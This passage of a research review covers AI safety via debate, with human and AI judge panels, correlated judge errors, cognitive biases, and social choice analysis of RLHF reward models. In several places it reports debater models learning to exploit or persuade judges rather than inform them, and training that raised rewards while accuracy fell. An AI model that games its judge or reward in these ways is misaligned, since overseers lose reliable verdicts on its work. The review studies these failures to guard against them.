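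The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important than this small gain. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable because on a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

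In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped, bringing her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference. Longer debates may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which is the situation debate was designed for.

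The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to mislead might behave differently from one that has only been told to.

The debaters learned to exploit the judge as well as to inform it. In early trials with no limit on the length of Bob's criticism, he soon won almost every debate. For their main results, Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words, which also stopped him from fully explaining subtle errors. They think models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found in a similar experiment that Alice's accuracy rose but Bob exploited the judge.

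Another test bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, which they suggest may have been because the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent. A player that can recognise the truth may therefore still struggle to get a judge to accept it.

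Both 2026 studies used AI judges on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. They don't show how people would judge the same debates, or whether a model trained on human verdicts would also keep its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions, where nobody can settle the dispute by checking the answer.

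## How panels of judges vote, deliberate and err together

A judge decides each debate, and a developer could use several people as judges instead of one. In 2019, Irving and Askell asked whether teams of judges are better than individuals. They also warned that majorities strengthen bad judgement as well as good. Condorcet's theorem implies this for any argument that misleads most judges.

Debate experiments have mostly used one judge per debate, so there was little evidence either way until 2026.

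### An experiment with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both single judges and panels. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. The basic experiment went like this:

1. Each person chose between two general claims, such as whether or not humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. This showed whether their prior belief was right.
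2. They chose between two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the specific claims. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.
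4. They chose between the specific claims again.

Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to believe the story about failed research. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief, so the researchers could see how often debate corrected judges and how often it misled them.

Other participants questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate, or discussed the debate with other people before giving a final answer.

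| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of three judges, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three judges weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. Among the single judges who read a debate, 20.7% switched to the right answer and only 4.3% switched away from it. With a consultant, 20.0% switched to the right answer and 22.5% switched away. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73.

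The gain for single judges may be smaller than the sixteen points in the table. The people who took part in discussions also read a debate alone first. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one sample and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. Across all three samples combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate than sixteen, particularly because the single judges in the table started well below the 50% expected from guessing.

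### How much voting added

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted, without holding any votes. Some of these people came from the discussion experiments, so the difference between 57.6% and 62.5% partly reflects who was in each sample.

The paper reports no direct test of panels against single judges. In an overlapping pool of participants, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, only about one percentage point below the majority vote.

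A rough calculation suggests a slightly larger benefit. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. The groups' votes gained 19.4 points, and Condorcet's formula can explain the difference. If three independent judges are each right 45.4% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. Raising each judge's accuracy by 13 points, to 58.4%, raises the majority's to 62%. Both majority figures are very close to what the researchers found.

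On this reading, voting made the groups slightly less accurate than their members before the debate and about four points more accurate afterwards. This is a small-scale example of what Irving and Askell warned about. It is only a plausible account of the gain, because it relies on starting accuracy inferred from the members' votes and on the assumption that their errors were independent.

Voting also left many initial mistakes uncorrected. After the debate, groups voted correctly 83.3% of the time if most members had started with the right general belief. If most had started with the wrong one, the rate was only 41.7%, up from 19.4%.

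Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any method, but its advantage over a simple majority came from just two of the 72 groups. Weighting may still help, because people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75.0% of the time. But a model rewarded for winning weighted votes could learn to make its supporters more confident, and the consultancy results show that confidence can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy.

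### Discussion after a debate

In the discussion experiment, groups of two to four people met in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. A researcher opened the chat and encouraged everyone to contribute, without taking a side. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Of the 127 participants, seven switched away from the correct answer and six switched to it. The participants' average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

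In a second version, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason for these results is that the participants had little to tell one another. They had all read the same debate, few of them knew much about the subject, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Discussion might help more if each judge had checked a different part of the evidence.

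The experiment is encouraging for debate with human judges, but provides less evidence about the kinds of question debate is meant for. The questions required specialised knowledge, not long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts had checked the researchers' statements. Carro and colleagues call their results for panels preliminary. They also didn't train a model on any of the verdicts, so the debaters had no chance to learn what persuades a panel.

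### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with AI judges. These models could already answer many of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% afterwards, a fall that was not quite significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

To study disagreement within panels, the researchers instructed each AI judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Every panel had a majority of one, such as two judges with the true belief and one with the false. Each debate went to one panel with a correct majority and another with an incorrect majority. Some panels were made up of copies of Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave them different invented personal backgrounds.

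| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the fall with required agreement and the rise with seven mixed judges were significant after correction.

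Discussion made the AI judges conform. When panels of three copies of a model were free to disagree, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a judge in the majority 8% of the time. When the panels had to agree, these figures were 54% and 5%.

Forcing panels to agree did the most harm when the majority had been right. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% on panels where most judges held the true belief. But about 4% of all the panels that had to agree never did, and the researchers counted them as wrong. These deadlocks could account for much of the overall fall of five points, so they may have lowered accuracy as much as bad arguments did.

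In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one, though the difference wasn't significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would cast doubt on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority instead gave up a correct answer less often than an incorrect one (11% of the time versus 28%).

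It isn't clear what made the mixed panels better, because they differed from the others in both their models and their invented backgrounds. Their judges were also the least likely to follow an instruction to hold the false belief, so more of them may have been able to contribute the right answer.

Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve its final accuracy with any method. This is weak evidence about panels in general, because the researchers had assigned the judges' beliefs, splitting them two to one or four to three. When the instructions determine the majority belief, extra judges have few independent errors to average out. To learn how often AI judges naturally make the same errors, researchers have to let them answer without assigned beliefs.

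### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Kohli measured this with nine AI judges from seven model families. Their nine votes were worth only about two independent votes, and the majority was rarely more accurate than the best single judge.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| How one sentence relates to another | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with different sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
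| Which of two explanations is more plausible | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% |

For the first three tasks, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Someone without an answer key couldn't know which judge was best, so a vote may still be safer than picking one at random. But if a developer can test the judges first, these results give little reason to pay for nine of them.

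Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. On the first task, all nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. A developer who asks people to review only the cases on which AI judges disagree would therefore miss these unanimous errors.

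Using models from different companies didn't prevent the judges from making similar errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family slightly reduced the number of effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

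Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tasks with human labels. This suggests that people's errors are less alike than those of AI judges. However, the estimate comes from labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled answers, not from real panels of ten. This method treats labellers as interchangeable, so it can't capture habits that particular people share across many questions.

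### How many people a panel of models can replace

A panel's effective number of votes depends on what the votes are for. The people whose ratings Kohli used often disagreed, and a developer might want to predict the full spread of their answers as well as the most common one. If 60 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 a third, a panel that unanimously chooses the first matches the majority but gives no sign that 40 people chose differently.

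*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* measures this with 32 models, including several released in 2026. It compares the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. The difference between the two is a squared error, and a small random sample of people would have such an error too. The number of people whose labels would be equally accurate is

human equivalent = expected squared error of one person's label / squared error of the panel.

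A panel of 32 models predicted the spread of human answers on three tasks. On one task, the panel's error was 0.197 and the expected error of a single person's label was 0.454, so the panel did about as well as 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 randomly chosen people. On the other two tasks, it did as well as 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise these three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, did as well as 1.5 people.

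By another measure, based on how varied the panel's errors are, the models were equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people on the first three tasks. Varied errors don't guarantee an accurate average, and the paper cautions against treating any of its figures as a general rate for replacing people with models.

It also finds that choosing judges well helps more than adding them. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced up to two with models that made less similar mistakes. The replacements ranked between 15th and last in individual accuracy, and the models they replaced ranked in the top six. But the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and better predicted the spread of human answers. These gains may shrink on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same set.

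A model can be a better judge than a person. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 got far more answers right before any debate than the human participants did. For factual questions whose answers a developer can check, one strong AI judge may be cheaper and more accurate than a group of people. The case for keeping human judges is strongest when the purpose is to learn what people think, or when nobody can check the models' answers, since twenty models that agree may all be making the same mistake. The case is weaker if people see a model's suggestions before they judge, as the study by Shi and colleagues suggested.

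### Biases that people share

People share weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way an argument is presented can change people's verdicts when the evidence stays the same. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

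The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each story, then produced 64 altered versions in which one side argued in a style meant to appeal to one of four common biases. They gave this style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other, which separates the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

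On average, the alterations shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to tell whether some biases matter more than others.

The size of the shift doesn't show how much ordinary debates suffer from the problem, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none the other way. They also instructed the debaters to argue in these styles, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn to do so in training.

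The order of speakers also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the same order in every version of a story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Some of the difference may therefore come from two of the stories being easier.

Other results suggest ways to help judges. Participants who correctly identified which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. These comparisons don't show that warnings or checklists would work, because the people who noticed the biased style or the physical evidence may have been better judges anyway. Liu and colleagues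 suggest testing checklists that ask judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide.

A vote can't correct a bias that affects everyone in the same direction. Suppose each judge is right 54% of the time, and a misleading style lowers this by 8.6 points to 45.4%. Even if their remaining errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote of 101 judges would fall much further, from about 79% to about 18%.

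### The case for diverse juries

Buhl and colleagues expect that training can average out judges' random mistakes even without a panel. A developer who can afford 3,000 verdicts could have three people judge each of 1,000 debates or one person judge each of 3,000. Both options reduce random error, but neither removes errors that all the judges share.

A panel is more useful if its members have different blind spots. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument for this by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a problem they call "judge hacking". They propose juries to reduce the risk.

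A simple example shows why the members need to differ. Suppose each judge reliably gets 10% of claims wrong. If they all get the same claims wrong, a dishonest debater can win on 10% of claims however large the jury is. If each judge's blind spots are independent of the others', at least two of three judges will be wrong about

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of claims. For a jury of seven, the share on which a majority is wrong is about 0.3%.

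Even 0.3% could be too much, because a debater that can choose which claim to argue about can exploit a jury that is rarely wrong by steering it to a claim it gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a jury stays accurate on the worst claims a debater could choose. Carro and colleagues measured average accuracy on assigned claims, so their results can't show whether a jury would meet that standard.

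They offer some support for diversity, since mixed panels of AI judges benefited from discussion while panels made up of copies of one model didn't. But they didn't test voting in mixed panels, or compare diverse groups of people with groups of similar people. Kohli's results also show that the members of a panel can look diverse and still make the same mistakes. It would be better to choose judges by comparing their errors on questions with known answers than by their employer, background or model family.

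Choosing jurors who are accurate and make different errors is harder for the questions that most need a jury, because nobody has the answers. A developer could choose jurors using questions with checkable answers and hope that their errors also differ on the other questions. Jurors may also disagree because they want different things, and choosing them for accuracy wouldn't settle those disagreements.

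## What a model learns from judges who want different things

Judges who want different things from a model may each be right about their own wishes, so there is no correct answer to find by voting.

Suppose someone shows a model the first chapter of his novel, which isn't very good. The model could reply with blunt criticism (A), tactful criticism (B) or only praise (C). Of the people who judge these replies, 51% rank them A, B, C, because they think writers need honesty. The other 49% rank them B, C, A, because they think bluntness does more harm than flattery.

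RLHF has to give each reply a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one shared opinion. If no such opinion exists, fitting the scores amounts to an election, and the training formula determines the voting rule.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

That rule is close to one named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in France in the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the alternatives:

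Borda(y) = the average of P(y preferred to z) over the answers z that it could be compared with.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) pointed out that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in order of their Borda scores. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

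Training on the Bradley-Terry formula ends when no change to any score would reduce the total penalty. At that point, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

In the example, if judges compare all three pairs equally often, the average win rates are 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C. Tactful criticism has the highest rate, although a majority prefers blunt criticism. The fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. They reproduce these averages but give the wrong win rate for every pair.

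| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt (A) or tactful (B) | 51% | 33% |
| Blunt (A) or praise (C) | 51% | 69% |
| Tactful (B) or praise (C) | 100% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning then turns the scores into behaviour. If it reaches its theoretical optimum, the probability of each reply is proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(k × its score),

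where k is larger the less the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If A and B were equally likely before training, B becomes about twice as likely as A when k is 1, and about 35 times as likely when k is 5. A close disagreement among judges can therefore turn into nearly uniform behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe this narrowing as "preference collapse".

### Is the compromise a fault?

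There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last and 49% of judges rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours widely acceptable answers over answers with narrow majorities. This seems a reasonable policy for a model that gives everyone the same kind of reply. The usual objection is that the rule also favours bland answers, since an answer that some people love and others hate may lose to one that nobody minds.

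The result depends heavily on C, which nobody ranks first, and this is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B by 51% to 49%. If judges compare replies drawn at random, B wins only if more than 2% of the replies are pure praise, like C. The winner may therefore depend on how often a model happened to produce flattery when the developer collected replies to compare.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem. A language model can phrase one piece of flattery in dozens of ways, and each version adds another reply that B easily beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a reply less weight when many others are similar to it. This keeps near-duplicates from changing the scores much, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

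Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, this would record A as beating both B and C, so A would get the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote.

RLHF may also follow majorities when only one person labels each comparison. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a proof of this by Xiao and colleagues (2025). The proof is consistent with the Borda result, which assumes that the training data shows what share of people prefer each option in every pair. With one label per pair, a unanimous preference for B over C looks the same as a 51% preference for A over B, because each appears as a single win.

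This only partly reassures a developer who wants majority rule. A randomly chosen judge would prefer A to B only 51% of the time, so a single label is almost as likely to contradict the majority as to match it. Reward models also give similar replies similar scores. If a thousand people each label a different pair of blunt and tactful replies, the model may in effect pool their votes, and the Borda result could apply again.

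### What no rule can guarantee

It would be convenient if some other rule had no such quirks. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
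- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Borda's rule breaks the condition about pairs of options. Suppose the 49% decide that even blunt criticism is better than empty praise, so their ranking becomes B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. But A now beats C every time, which raises A's average win rate to 75.5%, so it overtakes B, which has 74.5%.

Majority votes on each pair do satisfy that condition, but they may not produce a ranking, even when every person's own ranking is consistent. If three groups of equal size rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

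Dong and colleagues show that a reward model cannot fit such a cycle. To predict a two-thirds majority, the model has to score the winner higher than the loser by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A would then have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50:50 split for every pair.

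They also find that making reward models distinguish more finely between replies can worsen their fit to people's preferences. A model that can't distinguish two replies has to give them the same score, which hides some real preferences but may also hide cycles. Finer distinctions may expose more cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In tests on synthetic data and three datasets of real preferences, a model with an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

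Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model that adds up weighted features of the text can rank one answer above another even if every judge prefers the other. This violates Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences, which seems the easiest of his conditions to satisfy. RLHF does satisfy it if the reward model can give each answer any score, but real reward models have to calculate scores from features of the text.

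Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found an example that needs only one judge. With convenient numbers, it works like this. The judge cares about two features of an answer, accuracy and warmth, and gives accuracy five times as much weight. Three answers differ in these features:

| Answer | Warmth | Accuracy | Value to the judge (0.2 × warmth + accuracy) |
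|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The judge prefers X to Z and Z to Y. Training sets the reward model's weight for each feature, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Y and Z are so alike that changing the weights barely changes the penalty for that comparison. The weights matter much more for the two comparisons with X, which is very different from both Y and Z. Putting almost all the weight on warmth fits those two comparisons best. The reward model then scores Z just below Y, although the only judge prefers Z.

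Disagreement among judges can have the same effect as the fixed budget for the weights, so the budget is less artificial than it may look. When some judges prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two scores increases the training loss whichever score is higher, so training keeps the weights small.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose weights are limited. In an idealised setting, they restore unanimity for the simplest reward models by spreading the comparisons evenly over every kind of difference between answers. Such a model can still go against a consistent majority.

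These proofs show what can happen, but not how often. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that guarantees meant to cover every case can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. A large group of judges will also rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think their result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace the judges. An answer could then be less helpful and less honest than another and still earn a higher reward.

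### How much users can lose on average

A rule may have odd properties and still leave most people satisfied. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore asked how well RLHF serves users on average. They suppose that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every answer, and chooses between two answers with

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (benefit of x − benefit of y))).

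This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person at a time, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If β is 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks an answer worth 0.05 over an answer worth 0 only 56% of the time. A method's distortion is

the highest average benefit any allowed model could provide / the average benefit of the trained model,

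in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the benefit they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons give little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 11% of users have reading difficulties and get a benefit of 1 from answers in very plain language and 0 from any other style. The other 89% get 0 from plain language and 0.05 from each of many ordinary styles. With β at 5, plain language wins about half its comparisons with each ordinary style, so it looks about as good as they do. But its average benefit is 0.11, compared with 0.044 for an ordinary style.

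Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If RLHF is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of this, or about 6.4.

The result that started the dispute is that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the model can drift from the starting model, as they normally do. For example, suppose that 97% of users value detailed answers at 1, short answers at 0.2 and rhyming answers at 0, while the other 3% value rhyming answers at 1 and everything else at 0. Detailed answers appear in the comparisons about 150 times as often as either of the other kinds, but the starting model hardly ever writes them.

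With β at 5, short answers beat detailed ones 3.2% of the time, and rhymes beat detailed ones 3.6% of the time, because a few people love rhymes. Since nearly all the comparisons involve detailed answers, rhymes get a higher score than short answers. The limit on drift prevents the model from learning to write many detailed answers, so it switches to rhymes, the higher-scoring of the other two. Short answers would have given users more than six times as much benefit as rhymes on average.

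*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view, attributing the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model tends to write. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. In what they call a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of an answer's frequency in the comparisons divided by its frequency in the starting model's output. If no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in that output, B is about 6.9.

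When there is no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, as it is for the best possible method. Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well at maximising average benefit.

Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and their results conflict less than the titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues had noted that their example relied on a mismatch and left open what would happen without one. The later paper supports the practice of having people compare answers drawn from the model that is about to be trained. But "decent" is relative to what any method could achieve with the same comparisons, and the users with reading difficulties would still be badly served. Both papers analyse theoretical worst cases, so neither shows how much real users lose.

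Average benefit is a debatable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the answer worth 2 to everyone. One comparison per person can't identify that answer, because people may split 50:50 whether they are indifferent between the two answers or strongly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

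### Other ways to combine preferences

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary RLHF. The table shows how each would handle the disagreement about the novel.

| Method | Reply to the novelist | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Tactful | Widely acceptable answers | Majority preferences |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | Tactful, if it must always give the same reply | Groups that would otherwise fare badly | Average benefit |
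| Nash learning | Blunt | Majority preferences | Minorities, even large ones |
| Population-proportional alignment | Blunt or tactful, roughly in proportion to support | Each group's share of influence | Compromise |
| Rules that enforce axioms | Blunt | Unanimous and consistent majority preferences | Standard training methods |
| Separate models of each person | Whichever the user prefers | Individual preferences | A common standard |

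Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off. This prevents a majority from outvoting a group with different needs, but it can leave most users much worse off. Suppose 95% of users value one answer at 0.9 and another at 0.5, while the remaining 5% value them at 0.3 and 0.4. The method picks the second answer, which raises the small group's benefit by 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 0.4. It also requires measuring every group's benefit on the same scale, since a group that gives everything low ratings would otherwise control the result.

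A gentler version sets a minimum benefit for everyone and maximises the average subject to that minimum. In the example, a minimum of 0.25 would allow the first answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the best model under such limits on harm, if people's preferences can be written as weighted sums of known features. The method needs an estimate of each person's preferences rather than one pool of anonymous comparisons.

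Nash learning treats training as a game between two models instead of scoring answers. Each model is rewarded for writing the answer that people are more likely to prefer, and the goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the model always gives it. In the cycle with three equal groups, the model gives each reply a third of the time, so it doesn't have to favor one arbitrarily.

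Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, regardless of the starting model or how the developer chose the comparisons. In the example with rhymes, it would directly compare the two kinds of answer the model can write, and about 71% of choices would favour the short ones. But Nash learning is just as sensitive to narrow majorities as an ordinary election. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when two answers are nearly tied, both RLHF and Nash learning can move entirely to the slightly more popular one. If two people out of a hundred change their minds, the model's behaviour may reverse completely.

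Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite answer to appear at least roughly in proportion to the group's size. The obvious way is to pick a person at random for each question and give that person's favourite answer, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Pooled comparisons don't always contain enough information to do this. If half the judges rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits 50:50. Every comparison also splits 50:50 if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, although then A is nobody's favourite.

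Their method instead works out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons. For the novelist's three replies, at most 51% of judges can have A as their favourite, because only 51% prefer it to B. At most 49% can have B as their favourite, and none can have C. These limits add up to 100%, so they determine the sizes exactly. Where the comparisons leave a range of possible sizes, the method aims for a policy that gives every group a reasonable share.

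But proportionality counts only people's favourites. A model that was blunt 51% of the time would often give a reply that 49% of people like least, even though tact is everyone's first or second choice. Kim and colleagues' method lets developers adjust how much it favours proportionality over an answer that would win every majority vote.

Ge and colleagues addressed the failures of unanimity and majority rule more directly, by adapting a voting rule. Its ranking always respects unanimous preferences, and also follows the majority on every pair when those majorities form a consistent ranking. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, the rule doesn't fit the usual way of training a reward model, which is to minimise a penalty over many comparisons, so they look for guarantees that developers could get by choosing the comparisons carefully instead.

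All these methods produce one model for everybody, but developers could also learn what each person wants. Halpern and colleagues explain that nobody will label thousands of answers to train their own reward model, so personalized methods usually assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate that mixture from a handful of choices. A developer can also fit a small set of reward models to the whole population. In the example, two reward models weighted 51% and 49% would reproduce all three win rates exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

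Personalisation is probably the best solution when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. One user can get tactful answers while another gets blunt ones. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle questions where a group must share one decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on preferences about who should receive donated kidneys, and each kidney can go to only one patient even if the people consulted disagree.

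### Labelling to win

The discussion so far assumes that judges answer honestly. But judges who know how a developer will combine their answers may get a model they like better by misreporting what they want.

Suppose the 49% in the example actually rank the replies B, A, C. As calculated above, A then wins with an average win rate of 75.5% to B's 74.5%. If these judges pretend to prefer empty praise (C) to blunt criticism (A), A's average falls to 51% and B wins. They get their favourite reply by lying only about the other two. No one could detect the lie from the comparisons, because judges who really prefer empty praise to blunt criticism would give the same answers.

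Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a rule always picks a single winner and any of three or more options can win, someone will sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, unless one person dictates the result.

The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship, because it uses chance. A person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then they want the model to follow their true preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works in their setting, and that developers can build a single model whose effects on people match the average effects of the lottery. They also describe a rule that settles each choice between two actions by a separate vote. The rule ignores how strongly people say they feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

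Ignoring how strongly people feel leaves the distortion in place, because the distortion came from missing that information. A developer who asks people how much they care can better serve the users with reading difficulties, but also gives everyone a reason to overstate their needs.

Other methods only limit what people can gain. Kim and colleagues' method caps how often a group can make the model give its favourite answer, and the cap depends on the group's size. If γ is a number between 0 and 1, the cap is

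γ × (the group's share of the population) + (1 − γ).

When γ is 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population can't get its favourite answer more than 10% of the time. When γ is 0.6, that limit rises to 46%.

Contractors who label unrelated examples and never see one another's answers may have little opportunity or reason to do any of this. The danger seems greater when a company invites the public to shape a model that will answer questions about politics or religion, because organised groups could agree on how to vote.

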